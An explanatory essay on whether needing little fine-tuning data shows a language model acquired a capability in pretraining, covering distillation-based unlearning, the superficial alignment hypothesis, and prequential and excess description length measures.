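# Does needing little fine-tuning data show that a language model learned a capability in pretraining?

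## What is being inferred, and from what?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large corpus (pretraining), then adapt it to particular uses, often by training it a little more on examples of a task (fine-tuning). Sometimes a handful of examples is enough for a model that had failed at a task to do it well. Many researchers infer that the model learned very little from the examples and had already acquired the skill in pretraining.

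*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives a small, clean example of the pattern. Lee and colleagues trained two models of 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), one on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and the other on the English alone. They then trained the first model to give the same outputs as the second, on both Korean and English text, until the measured difference between them was close to zero. The two models were then equally bad at Korean. Yet when both trained on Korean text for 500 steps, the first model improved much faster at every learning rate tested. The same thing happened with multiplication and division in place of Korean. A third network, which started from random parameters and copied the English-only model's outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as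 that model, so copying alone does not speed up learning. The first model learned faster because of something its parameters retained from earlier training.

Lee and colleagues counted training steps, but the argument is more often based on the number of examples. Two models start with the same score, then one reaches a high score after a few examples while the other needs thousands. Lee and colleagues also knew each model's history because they had created it. Usually a researcher sees only that a model improves quickly and infers its history from that speed.

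### Stages, checkpoints and adapters

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Many developers follow it with mid-training on selected data, often mathematics, code or instructions. Post-training is everything they do after that to shape behaviour, including instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs which score well). People use these terms loosely. The Interconnects blog essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* counts mid-training as part of post-training, and many models that companies release as "base" models have already had mid-training.

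Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset for a task. The saved model from which a run begins is its starting checkpoint, which can come from any of the stages above. Fine-tuning may change every parameter, or the researcher may freeze the model and train only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to it. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4 per cent as many. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share below 1 per cent of a model's parameters.

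A small adapter limits how much information fine-tuning can add to the model. A high score with a tiny adapter therefore suggests, much as a high score from a few examples does, that fine-tuning had little to add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, treats the problem as fine-tuning under a limit on information and studies how few trainable parameters are needed.

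### Loss as bits

Examples and parameters are both rough units. An example whose answer the model already expects adds almost nothing, while a surprising one may add a good deal. Information theory offers a finer unit, the bit. If a model gives the correct label (the answer in the training data) a probability p, that label costs

−log₂ p bits.

A label to which the model assigns probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode. A label with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of eight equally likely options. A label with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10 bits, and one with probability 1 takes none.

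This is the same quantity that training minimises. The usual loss for language models, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Software tends to use natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts the result to bits. A model that predicts labels better could therefore be used to transmit them in a shorter code. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) build on this point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* to define excess description length, their measure of what fine-tuning extracts from its data. A label that takes 3 bits to encode with one model may take a tenth of a bit with another, so "little information" always means little for a given model.

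### Demonstrated, latent and absent

A model demonstrates a capability if ordinary prompting brings it out. A capability is latent if the model has it but ordinary prompting does not bring it out, and absent if the model does not have it. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish latent capabilities from absent ones because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, models can start from the same score in both cases. Elicitation is training or prompting that brings out a capability the model already has, whereas teaching gives the model a capability it lacked.

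These definitions don't settle when a model "has" a capability. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to nearly every string of text, so in the strictest sense nearly every model can produce nearly every correct answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a practical test of whether the model can produce the behaviour within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. An answer with a probability of 1/1,000 is unlikely to appear in a single try, but has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a thousand tries. Li and Liu would use the term "elicitation" for training that makes such an answer common.

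They connect this to a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The ideal outcome of such training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, everything else gets 0, and β is 0.1, the multiplier for a correct answer is about 22,000. A correct answer that started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 ends up at about 96 per cent, while one that started at one in a trillion only reaches about two in a hundred million. Reweighting can therefore make a rare behaviour the normal one, while a behaviour that was practically out of reach remains very unlikely.

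Under a practical test, the same capability may count as latent if a thousand samples are allowed and absent if only ten are. Li and Liu accept this drawback. They also warn that an improved score alone does not show whether training elicited a capability or created one. The amount of information the improvement took could provide further evidence.

### The inference in both directions

Donoway and colleagues associate elicitation with few bits and teaching with many. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 experimental paper that uses the same measure, explicitly makes the claim about history: the amount of generalisable information a model learns "predicts the origins" of its capabilities. The argument is as follows.

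- Premise 1: Before fine-tuning, the model scores low on the task.
- Premise 2: Fine-tuning that supplies little information brings it to a high score on new examples of the task.
- Premise 3: A model without the capability would have needed much more information.
- Conclusion: The model had the capability before fine-tuning.

The argument for absence keeps the first premise and changes the rest.

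- Premise 2*: The model reaches a high score only after fine-tuning supplies much information.
- Premise 3*: A model with the capability, even a latent one, would have needed little.
- Conclusion*: The model lacked the capability before fine-tuning.

Premises 1, 2 and 2* report measurements. The inferences depend mainly on 3 and 3*, which are separate claims. Premise 3 is about models that lack a capability and 3* is about models that have one, so either could be true without the other. Premise 3 fails for any task that is easy to learn from a few examples, and 3* fails if a model can have a skill that only long training brings out. The Korean experiment is consistent with both premises, but it covers only one small setting and a capability that the experimenters had deliberately suppressed.

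The second premises also differ in how easy they are to establish. One success is enough to show that little information suffices. To show that much is necessary, a researcher would have to rule out every method that needs less, which nobody can do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, with or without access to a model's weights. They can report only upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist that no one has found. A badly chosen learning rate could also make a latent capability look absent. I would therefore trust a finding that little information is needed more than a finding that much is needed.

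### Three conclusions that look like one

"The model already knew how" can mean that the capability was in the starting checkpoint, that the model acquired it in pretraining, or that the complete capability was present, not just its parts. If its premises hold, the argument above establishes the first claim, but the other two need separate evidence.

A claim about pretraining needs evidence about the checkpoint's history. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested Olmo3-7B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. With randomly initialised parameters, the best score they could reach by any method was 1.1 per cent. With the pretrained checkpoint they reached 67.6 per cent, but this took a program (code plus compressed data or adapter weights) of about 5 million bits. With the post-trained checkpoint, making the program longer than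 about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. Someone who had only the post-trained model would see that reaching the capability took very little added information, and could correctly conclude that the capability was in the checkpoint. It would be a mistake to attribute the short program to pretraining, because most of the reduction in length came after pretraining, and the post-training data included the GSM8K training set.

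The third claim is about exactly what the model learned in pretraining. A model might be able to calculate percentages and follow a story about a shop, but never have combined the two to answer a question about discounts. A few examples might then show it how to combine them. Donoway and colleagues count this as elicitation, which in their scheme includes cases where a model knows the components of a task and gets better at using them. They reserve "teaching" for models that must learn the components from scratch. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that a finding of elicitation doesn't establish whether the model already had the whole skill.

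### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The popular form of the inference dates from May 2023. Developers were then adapting language models with instruction datasets of millions of examples and with human feedback from millions of interactions. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

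Crowd workers then compared the resulting model with other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent, Bard's in 58 per cent, and DaVinci003's (an OpenAI model trained with human feedback) in 65 per cent. It also did better than a model of the same size that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

They took these results as strong support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that if this is true, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. It was, but this shows only that a prediction of the hypothesis came true, and inferring the hypothesis from that needs premise 3 again. The study had no comparison model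 known to lack the relevant knowledge. A thousand examples is also more data than it sounds, about 750,000 tokens, with roughly nine tenths of them in the responses. At one bit per response token, a round figure chosen only for illustration, the responses would contain about 85 kilobytes of information.

*LIMA* also described training as having two stages, pretraining and then alignment. If those are the only stages, whatever alignment did not teach must have come from pretraining, so the first two conclusions are equivalent. They are not equivalent for a model that also went through mid-training, because the capability could have come from that stage instead.

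Later evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a thousand examples from a particular task worked far better for that task than fine-tuning on a thousand *LIMA* examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret their own measurements as support for the hypothesis, once "knowledge" and "capabilities" are defined. An Interconnects essay keeps the idea of elicitation but drops the word "superficial", arguing that post-training can change much more than style. The essay concedes that knowing when a skill is entirely new is hard, and suggests that it is often safer to assume the model met the skill in pretraining. That may be a sensible working rule, but a researcher who adopts it assumes that the skill came from pretraining, which is what the small dataset was supposed to show.

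### What depends on the answer

Safety evaluations try to establish what a model can do before people rely on it or misuse it. An evaluation that records only demonstrated behaviour will miss latent capabilities. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have drawn such capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. Donoway and colleagues argue that if a dangerous capability is latent, someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit it, whereas the barrier is higher and easier to predict if the capability is absent.

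To judge risk, an evaluator mostly needs to know how much fine-tuning it takes to bring out a capability. If ten examples are enough, the capability is a risk whether it came from pretraining or mid-training, and whether the model already had all of it or only the component skills. Its origin matters more to a developer deciding which stage of training to change. Filtering the pretraining corpus, which Lee and colleagues use as their gold standard, keeps a capability out only if the model would have acquired it in pretraining.

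## How can the information taken from fine-tuning data be counted?

Training examples can carry different amounts of information. The label for a multiple-choice question may be one token, while the worked solution to a maths problem can be several hundred, and the model can learn from each token. Examples also differ in how well the model already predicts them, and they overlap, so the thousandth sum of two-digit numbers may teach the model almost nothing that the first fifty didn't.

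A count of examples also doesn't show whether an adapter is big enough for a dataset. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports general agreement that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on very large datasets, which exceed the storage capacity of LoRA's parameters. Comparing a dataset with that capacity requires measuring both in the same unit.

Summing the bits needed to encode each label accounts for how long and how surprising the labels are. Redundancy is harder to account for, because whether a label is redundant depends on what the model has learned from the earlier ones. Prequential coding handles this by training the model on each label before encoding the next.

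### Sending the labels one at a time

"Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential", an idea that comes from a 1984 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. Donoway and colleagues explain it with an example in which Alice wants to give Bob a model she has fine-tuned. Sending the parameters could take billions of bits. But Bob already has the starting checkpoint, the training inputs and the full training recipe, including the learning rate and the random seeds. He lacks only the labels, so Alice sends him those.

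1. Alice and Bob both run the model on the first input and get the same probabilities for the possible labels.
2. Alice encodes the correct label using those probabilities, which takes −log₂ p bits, and sends it.
3. Bob decodes the label. Both then train their copies of the model on this example, so the copies stay identical.
4. They move on to the next input with the updated model.

If the model gives the first three correct labels probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 0.8, the message so far is 2 + 1 + 0.32 = 3.32 bits long. If the fourth example repeats the third, its label will probably need few bits, because the model has just trained on it. After the last label, Bob has the complete dataset and can make as many further passes over it as Alice did without receiving another bit.

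The cost of the whole message is the prequential description length (PDL):

PDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓᵢ = −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁).

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th input and label, and θᵢ₋₁ are the model's parameters after training on the first i − 1 examples. The total doesn't count the checkpoint, the training recipe or the inputs, so it also excludes anything the model learns from the inputs alone.

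The formula gives the sum of the losses on the first pass through the data, which training software already records. Training usually handles examples in batches, in which case the loss on each label is that of the model as it stood before the batch.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a coarser version in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, where they cut their data into 40 blocks of growing size. They encode the first block with equal probabilities for all labels, then train the network on all the earlier blocks before encoding each new one. The network may go over the early data many times before it reaches the later blocks, so the total is not comparable with one from a single pass over the same data.

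Donoway and colleagues call the total "prequential MDL", for minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest description of itself and the data together. However, the total is not necessarily a minimum. They acknowledge that a low learning rate can inflate it, and shorter codes exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares prequential estimates with "requential" ones, which come from a scheme where a teacher model stays close to the learner and guides it towards the target. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger. A figure in bits therefore depends on the code used, and it is safer to compare such figures with each other than to take any of them as the true amount of information.

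### From probes to whole models

Description length came into the study of language models largely through probing. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal representations to test whether they encode, say, a word's part of speech. The probe's accuracy is a poor guide to this, because a probe with enough data may learn the task by itself. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. By this measure, a property that is harder to extract takes more bits, even if the probe ends up just as accurate.

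Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) applied the same idea to datasets in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, named after the originator of the minimum description length principle. They measured how many bits it takes to encode the labels with and without some extra input, such as the answers to simpler sub-questions. If the extra input reduces the number of bits, the ability to produce that input is useful for the task. EDL takes its code from this work and applies it to the fine-tuning of a whole model, comparing starting checkpoints or tasks to find how much there was left to learn.

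The plain total has a serious fault for that purpose, because the representation it favours can change with the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed this by training probes for part-of-speech tagging on three layers of ELMo, an early pretrained language model. With 461 examples, the lowest layer gave the shortest description, about 12 per cent shorter than the middle layer's. With 474,838 examples, it gave the longest, about 75 per cent longer than the middle layer's.

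The ranking reverses because the total adds two quantities. The part due to learning stops growing once the model has learned what it can, but the uncertainty that remains in each label after learning keeps adding up with more data.

### Subtracting the cost that remains

Whitney and colleagues give an artificial example that separates the two quantities. Each input is a string of bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain hidden positions are 1. A learner gets either the raw strings or a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong.

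Suppose the strings are 20 bits long and the copy is wrong one time in ten. A learner that relies on the copy needs 0.47 bits for every label, no matter how many it has seen. An ideal learner that uses the raw strings needs 1 bit whenever a string is not a combination of earlier ones. This happens exactly 20 times, after which the learner can solve for the hidden positions and needs no more bits. Relying on the copy takes fewer bits in total at first, but more by the 43rd label. Learning the rule takes 20 bits, the same number needed to write down which of the 20 positions count.

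Whitney and colleagues proposed surplus description length (SDL) to isolate that price. The researcher chooses a target loss ε that counts as solving the task, and then adds up only the loss above it:

SDL = Σ max(0, Lᵢ − ε).

Lᵢ is the expected loss on new examples after training on i examples, and the sum runs over an unlimited stream of data. The target ε is subtracted because a predictor that already met it would still have a loss of ε per label. For the unreliable copy, the surplus over any target below 0.47 bits is infinite, as it should be, because no amount of data will let a learner reach the target using that copy.

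In practice, the stream only has to last until the model reaches the target, as long as more data doesn't make the model worse. If the data run out first, the method gives a lower bound. On the tagging task, with a target of 0.1 and 461 examples, it gave only lower bounds for all three layers. With the full dataset, it gave the lowest layer a surplus more than fourteen times the middle layer's.

Donoway and colleagues wanted a measure for small fine-tuning sets, where a model may never reach a preset target. They write SDL in a finite form, PDL − n × L*, in which L* is the lowest expected loss that any setting of the model's parameters could achieve. Nobody knows L* for a real language model. Excess description length (EDL) replaces it with the loss that the final model actually has on test data:

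EDL = PDL − n × L_test.

The subtracted term is the number of bits the final model would need to encode n new labels from the same source. The remainder is the part of Alice's message that fine-tuning turned into better predictions on new examples. This remainder is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss on a graph of the first-pass training loss.

The choice of test loss matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes an almost identical split into "excess" and "asymptotic" loss, but takes the final model's loss on the labels in the message. Yang and colleagues also subtract the loss on the training set, and call the result the prequential regret. It follows from the two definitions that

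regret − EDL = n × (test loss − training loss).

If a model memorises 10,000 random answers to four-option questions, its training loss falls to zero, so the regret equals the length of the whole message, about 20,000 bits. None of this information helps with new questions, and EDL leaves it out. Regret suits Yang and colleagues, who want a warning of poor generalisation that needs no test data. EDL is the better choice for studying whether fine-tuning taught a usable skill.

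### A worked example

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 10,000 four-option questions. Before fine-tuning, the model gives each option a probability of 1/4, so encoding a label takes 2 bits. After fine-tuning, the test loss is 0.2 bits per label.

Suppose the loss drops to 0.2 bits per label as soon as the model has trained on one label. The first label takes 2 bits to encode and the other 9,999 take 0.2 bits each, for a total of 2,001.8 bits. Encoding the same number of new labels with the final model would take 2,000 bits, so EDL is the difference, 1.8 bits.

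Now suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 2 to 0.2 over the whole set. Each label takes 1.1 bits on average, so the message takes 11,000 bits and EDL is 9,000 bits. EDL is 5,000 times larger than before, even though the number of examples, the starting loss and the final loss are the same.

If the loss never falls, the message takes 20,000 bits and the final model would also need 20,000 bits for new labels, so EDL is zero. Because a model that has learned nothing can have a low EDL, the argument for a latent capability needs a large improvement in the score as well as a low EDL.

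1.8 bits of information can save 1.8 bits on every later question, because one label can settle which rule the model should follow. Suppose a model gives equal probability to eight possible rules, and for some question seven of them give the answer "no" and one gives "yes". If the correct label is "yes", it provides 3 bits and eliminates seven rules; if it is "no", it provides 0.19 bits and eliminates one. The average is 0.54 bits, and for a label with two possible values the average can never exceed 1 bit.

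Donoway and colleagues use a similar case to explain why a few examples can have a large effect, but they overstate how much a label can reveal on average. They write that the mutual information between a label and the rule (the average amount that one reveals about the other) can be as large as the uncertainty about the rule, even if the label has little entropy. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a label with little entropy cannot carry many bits on average, although an improbable label may.

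### What raises and lowers the figure

EDL can come out negative in a single run. Its expected value cannot, as long as training does not worsen the expected test loss. Each label is new to the model at the moment Alice encodes it, so its expected cost equals the model's expected loss on new examples at that moment. Adding these up gives

expected EDL = n × (average loss along the first pass − final loss),

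where both losses are expected losses on new data. If no training step raises that loss on average, the final value is no higher than any earlier one and the difference cannot be negative. Donoway and colleagues mention two common ways of breaking the condition: a learning rate so high that the loss oscillates, and training that continues long after the test loss has started to rise. The training and test examples must also come independently from the same distribution.

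Alice always encodes the first label with the untrained model, so the expected EDL is at least the full improvement in loss, 1.8 bits in the example. It is at most n times that, or 18,000 bits, which it would reach if the loss stayed at 2 until the last label. Dividing EDL by the improvement gives a sort of effective number of examples, 1 in the fast case and 5,000 in the slow one.

Training in batches raises the lower limit on EDL. With 32 questions in a batch, the untrained model encodes the first 32 labels, so EDL cannot be below 57.6 bits however quickly the model learns. Batch size therefore matters when comparing very small EDL values from different experiments.

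A second relation links EDL to the total improvement:

starting loss − final loss = (starting loss − average loss) + EDL / n.

In the slow case, this is 1.8 = 0.9 + 0.9. In the fast case, nearly all of the improvement is in the first bracket, and EDL per example is only 0.00018 bits. EDL per example is a lower bound on the total improvement, and sometimes a very loose one, because the first bracket is never negative under the condition Donoway and colleagues set. They describe EDL as an upper bound on the improvement instead.

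SDL in its finite form exceeds EDL by n × (L_test − L*). If the best achievable loss in the example were 0.05 bits, the fast case would have an SDL of about 1,502 bits against an EDL of 1.8. The two measures converge with more data if the final loss approaches the best possible, but only per example. The difference between the totals can go on growing, because n may rise faster than the gap in loss shrinks. (The main text of the January 2026 paper misprints this relation and the one for expected EDL. The proofs in its appendix have them right.)

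EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose the loss stays at 2 bits until it drops to 0.2, which takes ten labels with one learning rate and a hundred with a lower one. EDL is then 18 bits in the first case and 180 in the second, for the same model, data and final score. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. But it makes it harder to infer from EDL what the checkpoint already contained. Keeping the procedure fixed helps when comparing checkpoints, though the chosen learning rate may still suit one better than another.

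Further passes over the data can also change EDL, although Alice sends nothing more. If the slow run had a test loss of 0.3 after its first pass and reached 0.2 only after several more, EDL would rise from 8,000 to 9,000 bits. A better final model is counted as having absorbed more information, so EDL values are easiest to compare between models that reach similar scores.

The code length measured in a single run depends on the order of the examples, although its expected value does not if the examples are independent. Donoway and colleagues show that the uncertainty in EDL per example shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so small datasets give noisy estimates, and they recommend reporting the variance. The uncertainty in total EDL grows with the dataset.

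A very small EDL is hard to measure in practice. For example, a loss of 0.2 bits per label might come from a well-calibrated model that gives its preferred option a probability of 97.6 per cent. Most labels then have a loss of almost zero, and a few have a loss of about 7 bits. Over 10,000 labels, the total varies by about 100 bits from one sample to the next, and a test set of the same size adds as much uncertainty again. An EDL of 1.8 bits would be too small to detect. It would be better to fine-tune on a single example, measure the test loss, and repeat this with many different examples. The expected EDL is still 1.8 bits, but errors in the test loss are no longer multiplied by 10,000.

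The result also depends on which tokens count as the label. Before fine-tuning, a real model rarely puts all its probability on the letters A to D. If half goes to other ways of beginning an answer, the correct letter starts at 3 bits instead of 2, and the extra bit comes from having to learn the format. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer or teaching the format beforehand, because learning the format can otherwise distort how EDL changes with dataset size.

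Researchers often divide EDL by the number of examples, label tokens or trainable parameters. Dividing by trainable parameters allows a comparison with how much an adapter can store. For an adapter with 65,536 parameters, an EDL of 9,000 bits is 0.14 bits per parameter, and an EDL of 1.8 bits is about 0.00003 bits per parameter.

### Random labels as a control

If EDL measures what carries over to new examples, it should be zero when nothing can carry over. Donoway and colleagues check this with random labels. Suppose the correct option in each of the 10,000 questions is drawn at random from four equally likely options. No model can predict a label before seeing it, so the message takes 20,000 bits, or 2 bits per label, if the model assigns equal probabilities to the options. No model can do better than 2 bits per label on the test set either, so the difference is zero however long training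 lasts.

That argument assumes a model that starts with equal probabilities and keeps them. A model that starts with a preference for "A" will first learn to drop it, which improves its predictions on new questions and gives a small positive EDL. A model that memorises the training answers over many passes may become overconfident. If this raises its test loss to 2.5 bits, EDL falls to about −5,000 bits. To cover memorisation, the proof relies partly on the theorem that expected EDL is not negative. But the theorem assumes that training does not worsen the test loss, and memorising random labels can worsen it. Stopping the training early avoids the problem.

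Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to near zero when they randomly permuted the labels, but they give no figures. A small remainder would not be surprising, because permutation preserves how often each label occurs. If "A" is correct 40 per cent of the time and the other three options 20 per cent each, a model can still save up to 0.08 bits per label by learning those frequencies.

The control supports the claim that EDL does not count training effort, but it doesn't help distinguish latent capabilities from absent ones. EDL is near zero both for labels that nobody could predict and for labels that the model could predict perfectly from the start.

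### Prediction, parameters and understanding

Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as the structure that fine-tuning writes into a model's parameters. The bits Alice sends literally encode only labels, not parameters. But Bob still ends up with the trained parameters, and Blier and Ollivier argued in 2018 that the message must therefore contain a description of them.

Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for the prequential regret. On average, the regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters, relative to the range of parameters that the same procedure would produce with other labels. The proof requires a condition on how well the model fits its training labels. They cannot check this condition directly, and it fails if the model underfits or memorises heavily. Of 99 image classifiers they trained on one dataset, three that underfitted badly had negative regret.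 The theorem doesn't extend to EDL, which is smaller than the regret whenever the test loss exceeds the training loss. It is safer to interpret EDL as describing the model's predictions than as measuring what its weights store.

EDL averages over the test set. If one question in a hundred is about chemistry, and fine-tuning cuts the loss on those questions from 2 bits to 0.2 without changing the loss on the others, the average loss falls by only 0.018 bits. A skill that is very important to a safety evaluator can therefore add very little to EDL on a broad test.

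Donoway and colleagues also say that EDL does not measure understanding or show how an improvement came about. For example, a question-writer who takes care over correct answers may make them longer than the wrong ones. A model could then learn from a handful of labels to choose the longest option. If the same writer produced the test questions, the model's score would rise sharply with an EDL of only a few bits, although the model might know nothing about the subject.

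## Why would little information point to earlier learning?

If Alice's message is short, Bob can end up with only a few different models. A few bits can't encode the answers to thousands of new questions, so most of what his model does must depend on what he had before the message arrived. This counting argument is sound, but Bob already had more than the checkpoint.

### Counting the models within reach

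Plus Magazine explains the counting with a road that keeps forking. A traveller who uses one bit to choose a branch at each fork can reach any of 2ⁿ destinations with n bits.

Fine-tuning has the same limit. Suppose the checkpoint, the training inputs and the whole training procedure, including the random seeds, are fixed. Then only the labels can vary, and each sequence of labels produces exactly one trained model. The code length of a sequence, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model, as it changes during training, assigns to the whole sequence. A sequence with a code length of k bits or less therefore has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. Since the probabilities of all possible sequences add up to 1, there are at most 2ᵏ such sequences, and fine-tuning on them can produce at most 2ᵏ different models.

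A 20-bit message can select one of about a million models. Suppose someone drew the correct answers to a test of 1,000 four-option questions at random, after everything else was fixed. The chance that a given model gets at least 900 right is less than 1 in 2¹³⁷², and the chance that at least one of the million does is less than 1 in 2¹³⁵². If 20 bits of fine-tuning do produce a score of 900, the answers must already have been related to the checkpoint, the inputs or the procedure.

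Factors other than the checkpoint could also explain why little information is needed. The inputs might contain hints, and the network's design and training algorithm make some patterns easier to learn than others. A researcher can isolate the checkpoint's contribution by repeating the same training from randomly initialised parameters, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did with Olmo3-7B.

The count is also accurate only if nobody adjusted the procedure after seeing the results. If a researcher tries 1,000 combinations of learning rate and seed and keeps the best, that choice can carry up to 10 bits of information. Choosing the most effective training example out of 10,000 can add another 13 bits. Alice's message includes neither choice. This hardly matters if the message is 10,000 bits long, but if a single example is said to be enough, the choices could carry more information than the label.

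The limit of 2ᵏ models applies to the length of the whole message, not to excess description length (EDL). With 10,000 random four-option labels, EDL is zero but the message is 20,000 bits long, and each of the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible label sequences may produce a different model. The fast learner in the earlier worked example had an EDL of 1.8 bits, but its message was 2,001.8 bits long, so the limit on the number of possible models is 2^2,001.8, rather than 2^1.8, or about three.

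Sometimes a low EDL implies that a short message would have been enough. EDL adds up how far the loss on each label, during the first pass, exceeds the final test loss. Suppose EDL is E bits, training lowers the loss by Δ bits per label in total, and the expected loss never rises. If the loss were still more than Δ/2 above its final value after 2E/Δ labels, the excess up to that point would total more than E. So the model must make at least half of its improvement within about 2E/Δ labels. For the fast learner, this is two labels. It actually needs only one, and a run that stopped there would have a 2-bit message, which could select at most four models. The counting argument therefore fits a run on a very small dataset better than it fits a low EDL from a large one.

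### How hard is the task without the model?

The counting argument is usually weaker than it looks with a random answer key, because real answers tend to follow rules, and some rules are short. For example, a few characters of code can answer a million questions about whether a number is even. A short message could convey such a rule in full, with no help from earlier learning.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues deal with this by comparing the programs that solve a task with and without access to a model. A task T, in their definition, consists of the possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a scoring function. The researcher also chooses a target score. Then:

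- C(T) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score on average.
- C(T | model) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read the model's weights.
- C(T) − C(T | model) is the information that the model holds about the task.

Suppose C(T | model) is 5,000 bits. If C(T) is a billion bits, the model holds almost a billion bits of information about the task, but if C(T) is 6,000 bits, the model holds only 1,000.

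A program with access to the weights can ignore them, so C(T | model) exceeds C(T) by at most a small constant. If a task is simple, C(T | model) is therefore low for every model, even one with random parameters. A low C(T | model) is evidence about the model only if C(T) is high. This is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues restrict the superficial alignment hypothesis to complex tasks.

The target score matters too. If "A" is the correct answer to 40 per cent of the questions, a program that always prints "A" reaches a target of 40 per cent, however difficult the questions are.

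A task can be hard to learn even when a very short program can do it, as with arithmetic. Vergara-Browne and colleagues let their programs run in Python and don't count the code of its libraries. Python multiplies two numbers with a single character, so C(T) for multiplication is tiny. By this definition, a model that multiplies perfectly still holds almost no information about multiplication. Yet a network that can't multiply may need a great many examples before gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting its parameters, finds a way to do it. So for arithmetic, the more useful comparison is with how much information the same training procedure needs when the model lacks the skill.

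There is also an upper limit on what a model can hold. A program could always include a description of the model and then use it, so

C(T) ≤ C(T | model) + length of the shortest description of the model + a constant.

The information a model holds about any task therefore can't exceed the length of the model's own description, apart from the constant. A randomly initialised network has a short description, consisting of a seed and the code that generates its parameters. If someone showed that a checkpoint held a billion bits about a task, nearly all of them must have come from training. That would be strong evidence of earlier learning, but it wouldn't show whether the learning happened in pretraining, mid-training or post-training.

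Nobody can measure the difference directly. Any program that works gives an upper limit on C(T | model), but showing that the difference is large also requires a lower limit on C(T), which means ruling out every shorter program that doesn't use the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose tasks such as translation, for which a high C(T) is plausible. I think that judgement is reasonable for translation, which requires a large vocabulary in two languages.

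Even a large difference between C(T) and C(T | model) might not mean that the model had already learned the task. Suppose the task is to answer "blue" to favourable film reviews and "green" to hostile ones, a code someone made up yesterday. C(T) is high because the program has to interpret English reviews. C(T | model) is low because the model can already do the main part, telling praise from criticism, and fine-tuning only has to supply the code. The model therefore contains a lot of information about the task before it has learned to do it.

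Alice's message is related to C(T | model) but not equal to it, because turning the message into a program requires adding the training code and the training inputs, which Bob already has. The inputs can make up most of the program. If a question has 100 tokens and the model encodes each in 2 bits, the question takes 200 bits, while a label that picks one of four equally likely options takes 2. A few bits of labels can therefore correspond to a program of thousands of bits.

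### Selecting something the model can already do

Counting shows that a short message can't contain a complex skill, but it doesn't explain how the message could bring one out. Donoway and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples select one of several things the model can already do. For instance, "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example with a number as its answer may be enough to show which kind is wanted. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* gives a similar account of adapters, in which the trained parameters encode how to access knowledge the model already has.

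If the model has m equally likely ways of responding, it takes log₂ m bits to pick one. More generally, the number of bits depends on how likely the behaviour was before fine-tuning, not on how complicated it is. A behaviour that would take a billion bits to describe from scratch takes only about 10 bits to select if its probability before fine-tuning was 1 in 1,000. A skill that the model has but very rarely uses can therefore take more bits to select than a common one.

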